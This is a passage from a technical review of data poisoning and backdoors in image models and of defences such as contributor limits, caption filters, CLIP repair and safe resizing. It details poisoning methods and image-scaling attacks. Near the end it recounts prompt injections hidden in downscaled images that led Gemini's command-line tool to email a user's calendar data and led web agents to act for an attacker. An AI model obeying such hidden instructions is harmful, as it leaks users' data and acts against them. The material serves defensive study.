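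The evidence for image enhancers is weaker still. The experiments on super-resolution models varied the share of poisoned images in a training set of fixed size, so they don't show what happens as the set grows. Few clean images contain an unusual trigger and could counteract the poisoned ones, which suggests that a fixed number of poisoned images might be enough for these models too. Until someone tests this, developers shouldn't assume a larger dataset is safer.

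### Limits per contributor and per class

A limit on each contributor's pictures can work well or badly depending on whether the developer applies it to the whole set or to each class. In the self-obfuscation experiment, Datta and Shadbolt poisoned about nine of the 22 backpack pictures in a set of 800. A limit of 2% of the whole set would allow each contributor 16 pictures, so one account could supply all nine. A limit of 10% of each class would allow each contributor only two backpack pictures.

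An attacker can get around either limit by opening more accounts. This table shows how many accounts the attacker would need to supply the same numbers of poisoned pictures as in the experiment.

| Class | Pictures in the set | Poisoned pictures | Accounts needed, limit of 2% of the whole set | Accounts needed, limit of 10% of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 303 | 121 | 8 | 5 |
| Car | 51 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
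| Backpack | 22 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The limit on the whole set is stricter for common classes and the limit per class is stricter for rare ones, so it makes sense to use both. Even with both, eight accounts would be enough to carry out any of the three attacks. If an account requires only an email address, one person could open all eight in an afternoon.

The developer therefore has to apply the limits to people or organisations instead of accounts. Requiring payment details or identity checks makes false accounts harder to create. The developer can also group accounts that share a network address, upload at the same times or send pictures from the same camera, and treat each group as one contributor. Careful attackers can vary all of these, so grouping makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

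Class limits are also a problem for enhancers, because their training pictures normally have no class labels. The developer would need to run an object detector over every new picture to count the backpacks. If the developer relied on contributors' descriptions instead, an attacker could label a backpack as a chair. Only the limit on the whole set restricts an attack that isn't tied to a class, such as the logo for any prompt, because such an attack spreads over many classes.

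For scraped data, a web domain is the closest equivalent of a contributor, and a caption word can take the place of a class. If a developer accepted at most ten pictures of dogs from each domain, someone who wanted to add 200 would have to control 20 domains. Carlini and colleagues mention the related idea of trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different websites. They leave the details to future work, and the rule would exclude most original photographs, which appear on only one site.

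Watching for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept works less well. Shan and colleagues compared random samples of 500,000 pictures from the same clean dataset and found that the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts they attacked. Counting pictures by source is more promising because it could reveal that one supplier provided most of the new pictures, even when the total looks normal.

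### Provenance records and quarantine

All of these limits require a provenance record for each picture. A useful record contains the account or web address that supplied the picture, the date, the batch, a hash of the original file, the labeller's name, and every later change. For generated pictures, it should also name the generator, so that the developer can find and remove everything the generator produced if it later turns out to be compromised. Jang and colleagues found that training on the output of a model that drew the logo half the time had about the same effect as training on a dataset with half its pictures poisoned.

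A provenance record is mainly useful after a developer discovers a poisoned image, because it lets the developer find the same supplier's other contributions. It does not show that an image is clean, since an attacker can supply accurate details along with a poisoned image.

Quarantine means holding new data out of training for a fixed time. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for datasets made from Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of the English encyclopaedia twice a month. They could predict when the copying software would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore make a malicious edit just before the article was copied, and the published copy would keep that edit even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles this way.

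They suggest making the copy, waiting, applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, and only then publishing. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Holding back uploaded pictures could help in the same way, but only if someone looks at them or complaints arrive during the delay. There may be nobody checking a private folder of uploads, whereas thousands of volunteers look for bad edits on Wikipedia. An attacker with a fake account can also wait out any delay.

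During quarantine, the developer can fine-tune a test model on the new batch and inspect its outputs. This is a reasonable check for attacks that work without a secret trigger, but a backdoor that needs one would stay inactive. If a logo appears in 10.5% of outputs, a reviewer who generates four pictures has a 64% chance of not seeing it. With 50 pictures, the chance falls to about 0.4%, although the reviewer would still have to notice that the same small mark recurs.

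### Trusted seed sets and snapshots

A trusted seed set is a small collection of images whose origin the developer can fully account for, such as photographs taken by its own staff. The developer can train a reference model on it and compare later models with that one, or reserve it as test data that no outside contributor could have altered. Adding a seed set to the training data doesn't cancel out poisoned images from elsewhere. Shan and colleagues attacked models pretrained on hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of each target, and a few hundred poisoned pictures still changed the images those models generated.

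Shan and colleagues note that methods for making a model forget particular data are impractical for large image generators, so returning to an older version is one of the few ways to recover from a successful attack. Developers can prepare by saving a dated snapshot of the dataset and the model's weights at every update. For example, if a supplier's pictures first entered the training set in March and the developer becomes suspicious in August, the developer can reload the February weights and repeat the updates from March onwards without those pictures.

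Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, though repeating a few rounds of fine-tuning may be cheap. According to Shan and colleagues, training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time and cost $600,000. If the suspect pictures were in the original training set, no earlier clean weights exist, and a company that only downloaded the model doesn't have the data to retrain it.

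Old snapshots also preserve poisoned pictures, so the developer should keep a list of withdrawn pictures and exclude them whenever anyone reuses an old snapshot. If contributors ask for their pictures to be deleted, the developer has to find them in every stored copy.

### Smaller datasets and excluded contributors

Stricter collection leaves the developer with fewer and often less varied pictures. A hash check removes every picture that a website has re-encoded. Identity checks put off volunteers who don't want to give their names, and small contributors may not be able to produce the paperwork that a picture agency can supply. If the developer then accepts pictures only from large suppliers, the subjects those suppliers photograph will make up a larger share of the training set.

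Limits on each contributor's share of a class are hardest to apply to rare subjects. Suppose all 22 backpack pictures came from four people, one of them an attacker. With a limit of two pictures each, only eight pictures would remain, and the attacker's two would make up 25% of the class instead of the intended 10%. Keeping every contributor to 10% requires at least ten independent contributors. For a subject that only two or three people photograph, the developer has to accept a larger share from each, check their pictures individually, or drop the class.

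## How can labels, captions and target images be checked?

Limits on contributors reduce how many poisoned examples an attacker can supply, but some may still get in. The developer can then check each image against its label, which is whatever the model learns to produce or match for that image. The label's form depends on the task.

| Task | Label | Poisoned example | What a reviewer can check |
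|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures | Class name | A dog with a white square in one corner and the label "cat" | Does the picture show a cat? |
| Captioning, or generating pictures from text | Caption | A deer with a trigger and a caption about a cat | Does the caption describe the picture? |
| Enhancing pictures | Target image | A small picture with a trigger and a large target full of noise | Is the target a sharper version of the input? |
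| Tuning a generator to people's preferences | Choice between two images | A good-looking image with hidden features, preferred to a worse one | Is the chosen image better? |

In the last example, the answer to the reviewer's question is yes, so the check finds nothing.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker tampers with an image but leaves its label correct. The simplest way is to add a trigger only to images that already show the attacker's chosen class. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP by adding a small patch to images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

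The result depended on the image encoder. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, poisoning 0.07% of the training pairs made the model classify 95% of other pictures with the patch as bananas. With ViT-B/16, a transformer, the success rate was only 19%. With false captions, poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough for 100% success on ResNet-50. Keeping the captions correct therefore required about seven times as many poisoned examples.

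An attacker can also change an image's features while keeping its appearance, as in Nightshade and *BadSR*. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the preference data that developers use to tune image generators. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary image until a public image encoder gives it features similar to those of an image showing the attacker's chosen content. The attacker then submits it for labelling next to a visibly worse image. An honest labeller prefers the altered image, and training then rewards the generator for the hidden content.

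The highest success rate in the paper is 96.88%, but the experiments include a setting in which the attacker also controls the labels. In the clean-label version, the attacker must know which encoder the developer uses and have a way to submit images. Duan and colleagues assumed the attacker could submit images and did not verify this on a real platform. Preference tuning is common. In their survey of 14 image generators, all five with public technical reports since August 2025 used it.

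### Shrinking the target and comparing it with the input

An enhancer's target y should be a larger, sharper version of its input x, so shrinking the target should give back the input. If D is the shrinking routine, the developer can calculate

e = D(y) − x

for every pair and investigate the large errors. Datta and Shadbolt made their small pictures by shrinking the large ones, so their clean pairs would have errors close to zero. They did not try this test on their self-obfuscation attack, so what follows is a calculation and not an experimental result.

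Suppose the attacker adds random noise n with standard deviation σ to the target, and D shrinks the picture fourfold by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels. The clean parts cancel, which leaves the error e = D(n). Averaging 16 independent values divides their variance by 16, so e has a standard deviation of σ/4.

If σ is 40 brightness levels out of 255, the error between the shrunken target and the input is 10 levels, or a PSNR of 28.1 dB. In a clean pair, rounding to whole brightness levels causes an error of only about 0.3 levels, or 59 dB, so the test could detect much weaker noise. But JPEG compression may change a clean pair by several levels and hide weak noise. The developer should set the threshold using pairs from a trusted source, and shrink the targets with the same routine that produced the inputs.

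The trigger also causes an error, because it appears in the input but not in the target. In the self-obfuscation experiment, it covered about 6.4% of the input's pixels. If those pixels typically differed from the original by 80 levels, the root-mean-square error over the whole picture would be about 20 levels, even with an undamaged target.

The developer should measure the error in small regions as well as over the whole picture. If noise with a σ of 40 covered only an object filling 1% of the picture, the error would be 10 levels inside the object but only one level overall.

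Mild blur can pass the test because it mainly removes fine detail, which shrinking removes anyway. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of b pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every p pixels by

exp(−2π²b²/p²)

When b is 1, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep only 29% of their contrast, but 4×4 averaging would erase them anyway. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels survive the shrinking and keep 98% of their contrast, so the test detects little change. A blur strong enough to hide a person would be easier to catch, because the 32-pixel stripes lose 71% of their contrast when b is 8.

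An attacker who knows about the test can also get strong noise past it. They subtract the average from each 4×4 block of noise, so that every block averages to zero and disappears when the developer shrinks the target. The noise keeps 97% of its original standard deviation. The attacker must also add an enlarged copy of the trigger to the target. But this noise spoils only detail too fine for the small picture to show, so if the deployer shrinks the enhancer's output back to the input's size, the object should reappear.

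A developer can avoid most of these problems by accepting only large pictures and making the small ones itself, because the attacker then no longer controls how inputs and targets are paired. An attacker can still add noise that averages to zero within each block of pixels, which stays in the target but vanishes from the input. Cropping one to three pixels from the edge before shrinking would shift the blocks, so the noise would no longer cancel out and more than half of the usual error would return.

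### Scoring how well a caption fits its picture

CLIP can turn a caption and its picture into vectors. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, often called the CLIPScore, measures how well the caption fits the picture, and the developer can remove the pairs with the lowest scores. This assumes that the attacker's captions do not fit their pictures and that the copy of CLIP has no backdoor.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested the score on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. Averaged over nine attacks, a random poisoned pair scored lower than a random clean one 96% of the time, but to catch every poisoned pair, a developer would have had to remove 45.84% of the clean ones.

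CASCADE uses a captioning model to estimate the vector each picture's caption should have. It compares the real caption's CLIPScore with that of the estimate and treats the 100 pairs with the largest gap as probable poison. It then checks how closely the remaining doubtful captions resemble the captions in those 100 pairs. Poisoned captions tend to resemble each other because an attacker who wants every triggered picture to count as a banana has to write many captions about bananas.

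To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to remove 5.79% of the clean pairs, compared with 7.85% for DAO, an outlier search that Huang and colleagues applied to CLIP. In a set of three million pairs, that would be about 173,000 clean pairs for CASCADE, 234,000 for DAO and 1.37 million for CLIPScore. The researchers could calculate these figures because they knew which pairs were poisoned, but a developer doesn't know this and so can't tell when every poisoned pair has been removed.

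The comparison with DAO also contains an error or mixes results from different runs. For the simple BadNets attack, the paper reports that DAO caught every poisoned pair with a false-positive rate of 2.06%. This implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the paper gives 0.953.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how CASCADE worked. These attackers optimised the trigger to make pictures resemble the target class and wrote varied captions. The share of clean pairs that a developer would have to remove rose to 11.38%. CASCADE's statistical guarantee limits how many poisoned pairs it misses, but it assumes that the 100 reference pairs are typical of all the poisoned ones. The method picks the most mismatched pairs as references, so they may not be typical. It also picks 100 pairs even when the dataset contains no poison.

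Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from the fact that poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction, however natural each one looks. TraceGuard measures six properties of each pair relative to the rest of the dataset. For one of these, it finds the k pictures most similar to picture i and averages the similarity between their captions and caption i:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ tᵢ · tⱼ

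Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the captions' vectors, scaled to length 1. A low value means similar pictures have different captions. TraceGuard also measures how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. It ranks every pair by each property and finds pairs near the top of several rankings. It does not need the poison rate to set how many pairs to remove.

Across 19 test set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on the remaining data. The missed examples could still matter in a large dataset. If 0.5% of three million pairs were poisoned, removing 98.4% of them would leave 240, or about 0.008% of the original set. That is slightly less than the 0.01% at which the patch with false captions worked every time in the tests by Huang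 and colleagues, though the pairs that a filter misses may be less effective. Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard failed against some attackers who knew how it worked and that it removed data from sets with no poison.

### Outliers, duplicates and clusters

Huang and colleagues look for pictures whose internal representations have no close neighbours. They first train CLIP on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor. The model then represents triggered pictures similarly to each other and differently from everything else. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a triggered picture in a random batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, in which case even its nearest neighbours in the batch are far away.

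One of their scores, SLOF, compares the distance d_k(q) from picture q to its kth nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of those neighbours, o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q) / d_k(o)

A value well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbours. DAO adjusts this score for how the data spreads out around each neighbour.

The researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for two, while performance on clean pictures barely changed. The search took 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, but training the model beforehand took about 100 processor hours.

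Clean-label poison was harder to find. The researchers achieved an AUROC of 97% when they searched with a ResNet-50 model but only 71% with ViT-B/16. They suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training whichever model the developer wants.

The search also found problems that nobody seems to have planted. CC3M contains 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Using trigger inversion, the researchers recovered a cake-like pattern from their own CLIP model and from a public OpenCLIP model. Adding the pattern to test pictures gave attack success rates of 92% and 99%. Counting repeated captions could have flagged these pictures before training.

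Duplicate searches work only if the attacker reuses material. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that adds each picture twice, once clean and once with a faint trigger, and changes one word in the second caption, so that "A man sits on the chair" becomes "A dog sits on the chair". They suggest searching for nearly identical pictures with slightly different captions, but did not test this. They also note that an attacker could avoid the search by generating a different picture and rewording its caption.

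Two older methods look for groups in a trained model's internal values:

- Activation clustering takes the values from the last hidden layer for all examples with the same label and divides them into two groups. A small, compact group may be poisoned. The method assumes that the poisoned examples are a minority and that their internal values differ clearly from those of clean examples.
- Spectral signatures looks for the direction v in which the internal values vary most. If hᵢ contains the values for example i and μ is their average, the example's score is ((hᵢ − μ) · v)². The method assumes that the trigger causes much of the variation in that direction.

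Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering separated the poisoned captions from the clean ones in experiments by Fan and colleagues. They tested spectral signatures on 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned examples and found no clear dividing line between the two groups' scores. They suggest that the trigger leaves only a weak signal because it changes just one word of the caption. Their test of activation clustering is less convincing because, according to the paper, it used 1,000 poisoned and 200 clean examples, and the method assumes that poisoned examples are the minority. Unless that is a misprint, the test is weak evidence of how the method performs in normal use.

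### Backdoors in captioning models and filters

Some developers use a model to write captions for their training pictures. If that model has a backdoor, an attacker can use it to mislabel the data without editing the captions directly. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research that attacked text-to-image models in this way.

The attack by Fan and colleagues shows how hard such a backdoor can be to notice. Its trigger is a 16×16-pixel patch in the middle of an object in a 256×256-pixel picture, and it changes each pixel value by at most 20 levels. In one example, the captioning model called a dog a cat but described the rest of the scene correctly. Poisoning 5% of the training examples gave success rates of 81.2% to 85.7% on two sets of Flickr photographs. On the larger COCO dataset, poisoning 2.1% gave rates of 86.3% to 89.5% across three models.

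An attacker could then publish pictures of dogs with the trigger. A developer who captioned them with the compromised model would pair these pictures with captions about cats, and an image generator trained on enough of these pairs might draw dogs when asked for cats. Fan and colleagues did not test this last step. The position of the trigger would also matter, since the success rate fell from 85.7% to about half when they moved it from the centre of the object to a corner.

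Cruder attacks are easier to notice. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, poisoned 30% of the training pictures and gave them all the caption "you are under attack". The backdoor worked on 94.64% of triggered pictures in one dataset and 97.56% in another. But counting repeated captions would have exposed the poisoning before training, and the finished models also produced that caption for 2% to 5% of clean pictures.

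A poisoned CLIP would undermine filters that use it. Suppose a trigger makes CLIP classify any picture as a banana. A street scene with the trigger and the caption "a photo of a banana" would get a high CLIPScore, so the filter would keep it. The same picture with an accurate caption would get a low score, and the filter might remove it. CASCADE and TraceGuard also rely on public pretrained encoders, so a developer has to check those encoders before trusting the results.

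A second model can help with these checks. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method that compares a suspect CLIP model's list of the objects in a picture with a segmentation model's list. A mismatch may point to the region containing the trigger. But the segmentation model receives CLIP's list as a prompt, so the comparison is not fully independent. Two models can also share a backdoor if they were trained on similar web data. In the birthday-cake case, one model was trained on CC3M and the other on the larger CC12M.

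### Repairing a poisoned CLIP model

Someone who has only the finished model can try to repair it by fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP adds training steps that compare altered versions of the same picture, and altered versions of the same caption, with each other. This strengthens what each encoder learns by itself and weakens the link between a trigger in a picture and a target in the text.

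*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds two new captions for some of the pictures. For "a brown dog chases a red ball", one could be "dog chases ball" and the other "brown cat chases red ball". Training pulls the picture towards the first caption and pushes it away from the second. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target without the defender having to know what either is.

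The hardest test was BadCLIP, an attack whose trigger makes a picture's features resemble those of real pictures of the target. It succeeded 99.27% of the time before repair, 96.22% after ordinary fine-tuning, 69.87% after CleanCLIP and 17.85% after CleanerCLIP. CleanerCLIP also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 58.77% to 51.29%. Xun and colleagues took the clean data for the repair from the same 500,000-pair collection they used for the attack. A deployer would probably have to use different data, which could give worse results. Xun and colleagues did not test triggers in text.

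Chen and colleagues compared several repairs and filters in 2026. The table gives their results, with averages over nine attacks. InverTune, a newer repair, combines trigger inversion with selective fine-tuning.

| Defence | Works on | BadCLIP success | Average attack success | Average accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.85% | 80.37% | 58.90% |
| CleanCLIP | Finished model | 89.60% | 19.74% | 54.32% |
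| CleanerCLIP | Finished model | 17.85% | 6.48% | 52.72% |
| InverTune | Finished model | 0.49% | 0.46% | 55.92% |
| DAO | Training data | 11.62% | 3.71% | 56.07% |
| CASCADE | Training data | 0.26% | 0.12% | 58.17% |

The comparison does not independently confirm the CleanerCLIP results. Chen and colleagues state that they reran every method, but their CleanerCLIP figures for six attacks match those in the original paper to two decimal places. They also developed CASCADE, which performed best. Even so, the results support filtering the data and retraining for a developer who has the training set, and InverTune for a deployer who has only the model.

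### Checking the people who label the data

In independent double labelling, two people label the same picture without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. Suppose 5% of labellers work for an attacker and the platform assigns pictures at random. The attacker would control 5% of the labels if each picture had one labeller, but would control both labels on only about 0.25% of pictures if each had two. An attacker with many accounts can raise that share.

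Two people rarely write the same caption, so the second person can instead list the main objects in the image before seeing the first person's caption. Software can then look for contradictions, such as a dog in the list and a cat in the caption.

Developers can also test labellers by mixing in pictures whose correct labels are already known. If a careless labeller gets 5% of pictures wrong, 60 test pictures have a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. But this method is weak against backdoors, because the developer doesn't know which secret trigger to include in the test pictures. An attacker who mislabels only pictures with that trigger can label every test picture correctly.

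Auditing a sample of each person's real work avoids this problem. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 labels someone wrote are malicious, checking 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking 150 raises this to 96%. If those 20 were the only malicious labels in a set of 100,000, checking 1,000 at random from the whole set would have only an 18% chance of finding one.

Checking 150 pictures from each of 100 labellers means 15,000 checks, so a developer may have to concentrate on new accounts and rare classes. When an audit finds a suspicious label, the developer should check all the other labels from that account before deciding whether the suspicious one was a mistake.

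The developer should audit the people who supply images separately from those who label them. Duan and colleagues note that labelling platforms already use questions with known answers and trust scores, and that the altered images in their attack pass these checks by design. The labellers are honest, and only the record of who submitted the images leads back to the attacker.

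## How can pre-processing be hardened?

A deployer has to harden the pre-processing itself to defend against altered images that arrive while the pipeline is running and enhancers trained by someone else, because screening the training data addresses neither. Fixed steps are easier to harden than trained models, since an engineer can work out exactly what a resizing routine does to each pixel. Researchers have tested few defences for the trained models.

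### Why a picture can change when software shrinks it

To shrink a picture, a routine places a small window at regular intervals and calculates each new pixel from the old pixels inside the window. If the window is narrower than the interval, the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged and alter only the ones that the routine reads. At full size, the altered pixels are scattered specks in an ordinary picture, but the smaller picture is calculated entirely from them.

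Xiao and colleagues introduced this image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They used it to fool image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without being told which routine or picture size each service used. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, then explained why it works. If β is the factor by which the routine shrinks each side and σ is the width of its window in pixels, the share r of pixels that it reads is limited by

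r ≤ (σ / β)²

Bilinear resizing without smoothing has a window two pixels wide. When it shrinks a picture fourfold, it reads at most two of every four pixels along each side, or a quarter of the picture. At eightfold, it reads two of every eight, or about 6%. The attacker controls how much the picture shrinks, because the service must shrink a larger upload more.

To build the attack picture, the attacker starts with a harmless picture S and a hidden picture T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

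min ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint keeps every pixel of the downscaled image within ε of the hidden picture. The attacker needs to know the scaling routine and the final size, but nothing about the model that receives the image.

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries, OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. The table applies their formula to the window widths they found. Other versions may differ.

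| Routine | Window width | Largest share read, shrinking 4× | Largest share read, shrinking 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 2β | 100% | 100% |
| Bicubic, Pillow | 4β | 100% | 100% |
| Area averaging, all three libraries | β | 100% | 100% |

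The researchers also showed attack pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture once the shrinking factor passed five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines, they always noticed it, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

An attacker can also use image scaling to plant a backdoor. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), Quiring and Rieck apply the technique to training data, where a trigger that is invisible at full size can appear once the training software shrinks the picture. A reviewer who checks only the original would approve it, so reviewers should look at each picture at the size the model receives.

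### Safe resizing

Area averaging replaces each block of pixels with its average, so every pixel counts equally. Suppose an attacker wants to make one pixel 100 levels brighter in a picture shrunk fourfold in each dimension. With nearest-neighbour resizing, they brighten one pixel by 100 levels in a block of 16. With area averaging, the changes within the block must add up to 1,600 levels. No pixel can rise by more than 255, so the attacker must alter at least seven of the 16, and a viewer will see the whole block brighten.

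Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area averaging. Both made every picture fall into the attacker's class when shrunk, but largely overwrote the original. The PSNR between the original and the attack picture averaged 8.6 dB for one attack and 6.7 dB for the other, or typical errors of about 95 and 118 brightness levels. Choosing a harmless picture that resembled the hidden one raised the averages to 16 and 12 dB, but the hidden picture was still visible.

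Area averaging dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them. The classifier no longer gave the answer the attacker wanted, but its answer was not always correct. Averaging can also blur detail that a later model needs, and it takes longer than nearest-neighbour resizing.

The researchers' alternative is a filter that runs before the usual resizing routine. It finds the pixels that the routine will read and replaces each with the median of the neighbouring pixels that the routine will not read. This blocked every ordinary scaling attack in their tests. A classifier gave the original answer for at least 99.6% of the repaired attack pictures and for 98.9% to 99.6% of unattacked pictures. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead of calculating the median, achieved between 88% and 98% on both. Either filter took roughly a tenth of the time the classifier needed per picture.

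Some libraries also have an antialiasing setting, which smooths the picture before shrinking it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that turning it on completely stopped the attack studied there but reduced performance by a couple of percent.

An engineer can check any image-shrinking routine without reading its code. To test fourfold shrinking, they can make 16 pictures, one for each position in a 4×4 block. Each picture is black except for a white pixel at that position in every block. Area averaging turns all 16 into the same dark grey, with a brightness of about 16 out of 255. A bilinear routine without smoothing would typically turn four of them into a grey of about 64 and the other 12 completely black. The routine does not use the pixels that were white in those 12 pictures.

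These defences stop someone from hiding a whole picture, but an adversarial example requires much less control over the resized image. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) built an attack that draws random noise at the size the model receives, calculates which change to the full-size picture would produce that noise despite the defence, and queries the model to see whether the label changes.

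Four of the five defences tested, median filtering and all three methods for detecting scaling attacks, still left a weakness that made adversarial examples easier to create. Only the random filter did not leave this weakness. A deployer who installs safe resizing therefore still has to deal with adversarial examples.

### Hidden instructions in deployed systems

The attack has a new use against models that read text in pictures. The hidden picture can contain an instruction, and a model that follows it may act on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

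The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an image-scaling attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the tool shrank it without showing the result. The smaller version contained instructions to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The tool carried them out because the default settings for its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action automatically.

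The company also succeeded against Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. In Vertex AI Studio, the user sees the full-size picture while the model receives the small one.

For bicubic resizing, the attacker picks a picture with large dark areas and brightens the pixels that carry the most weight in the calculation. Shrinking the picture turns the background red and leaves the hidden letters black. Trail of Bits sent services test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to find out which resizing routine they used. The 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* also covers dithering (which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots) and changes to audio.

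Trail of Bits recommends that deployers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a service has to transform a picture, it should show the user what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. Sensitive actions should always need the user's explicit approval. The company advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing algorithm, which seems to contradict Quiring and colleagues. But its examples use nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, so they don't show that area averaging fails. It makes sense both to use area averaging and to require approval.

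Approval matters because a newer attack does not depend on skipped pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend large letters into busy textures such as leaves and woven cloth. The texture hides the letters at 512×512 pixels, but shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the letters. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a model reported the text in the small version but not at full size.

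The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash when pictures were shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The average fell to 17.68% at 128×128, 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. A deployer can therefore avoid most of the risk by not shrinking pictures that far. Reading the text also rarely led to harm. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages and let two AI agents browse them, the agents acted in the attacker's favor in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for the baseline.

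Filtering didn't help in a separate test on one open model. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time after area averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression or blurring. All four preserve large shapes, including the hidden letters.

Zhao and colleagues got better results with ScaleGuard, which compares the text visible in a picture at full size with the text visible in nine smaller versions. If text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the original, ScaleGuard rejects the picture. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker retrained the generator on pictures that had got past ScaleGuard, the rate was 42.5% without the defence and 15.0% with it.

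ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean pictures in the main test, but with so few pictures the true false-positive rate could still be about 4%. It also has to read ten versions of every picture, and the researchers did not measure how long that takes.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, had also proposed comparing versions of a picture at several sizes, but tested no defence. Their attack repeatedly adjusts a picture based on the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report success in 87 or 91 of 100 trials, depending on the search method, although the paper's summary gives 84.5%. The test used only 20 pictures. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances they report correspond to typical errors of 18 to 22 brightness levels, or a PSNR of 21 to 23 dB. Quiring and colleagues required more than 25 dB to call two pictures a strong match.

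### Defences for a trained enhancer

A backdoored enhancer needs different defences, because a correct resizing routine will pass the trigger on to it. Guo and colleagues note that most backdoor defences were designed for classifiers and that few studies cover super-resolution. The table lists the main options. "Untested" means that the studies of backdoored enhancers discussed here report no result.

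| Measure | Result against a backdoored enhancer | Cost in image quality | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the detector on the raw and enhanced pictures | Untested | None | A second detector pass |
| Compare the enhanced picture with its input | Untested | None | One resize and a subtraction |
| Compare two enhancers | Untested | None | A second enhancer pass |
| Crop or shift the input at random | Untested | Loses the edges | Very small |
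| Reduce the number of brightness levels | Attack still worked at least 70% of the time (Guo and colleagues) | Visible bands in smooth areas | Very small |
| Compress the input as JPEG | Success fell gradually (Guo and colleagues) | Removes detail the enhancer needs | Very small |
| Fine-tune on trusted pictures | Backdoor remained after 50 passes (Jiang and colleagues) | Depends on the new data | Extra training, once |
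| Prune the network | Untested | Probably loses fine detail | Once, plus retraining |

**Comparing raw and enhanced pictures.** The deployer enlarges the raw picture with ordinary resizing, runs the detector on both this picture and the enhanced one, and compares the results. An enhancer without a backdoor should help the detector find more people, so it is normal for the detector to find someone only in the enhanced picture. It is suspicious if the detector finds someone only in the raw picture, because the enhancer may have hidden them.

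This check works least well on pictures that most need enhancement, because the detector misses more in the raw versions. If the detector finds 80% of people in raw pictures, the check cannot reveal more than about 80% of the people the enhancer hides. It also can't identify attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there, since these look like successful enhancement.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day. If an enhancer without a backdoor loses a person in 0.1% of them, staff will get 864 alerts a day from that camera. The deployer could send an alert only when the disagreement lasts for several frames. Or it could skip the alerts and accept a detection from either version, but it would then also accept the false detections from both.

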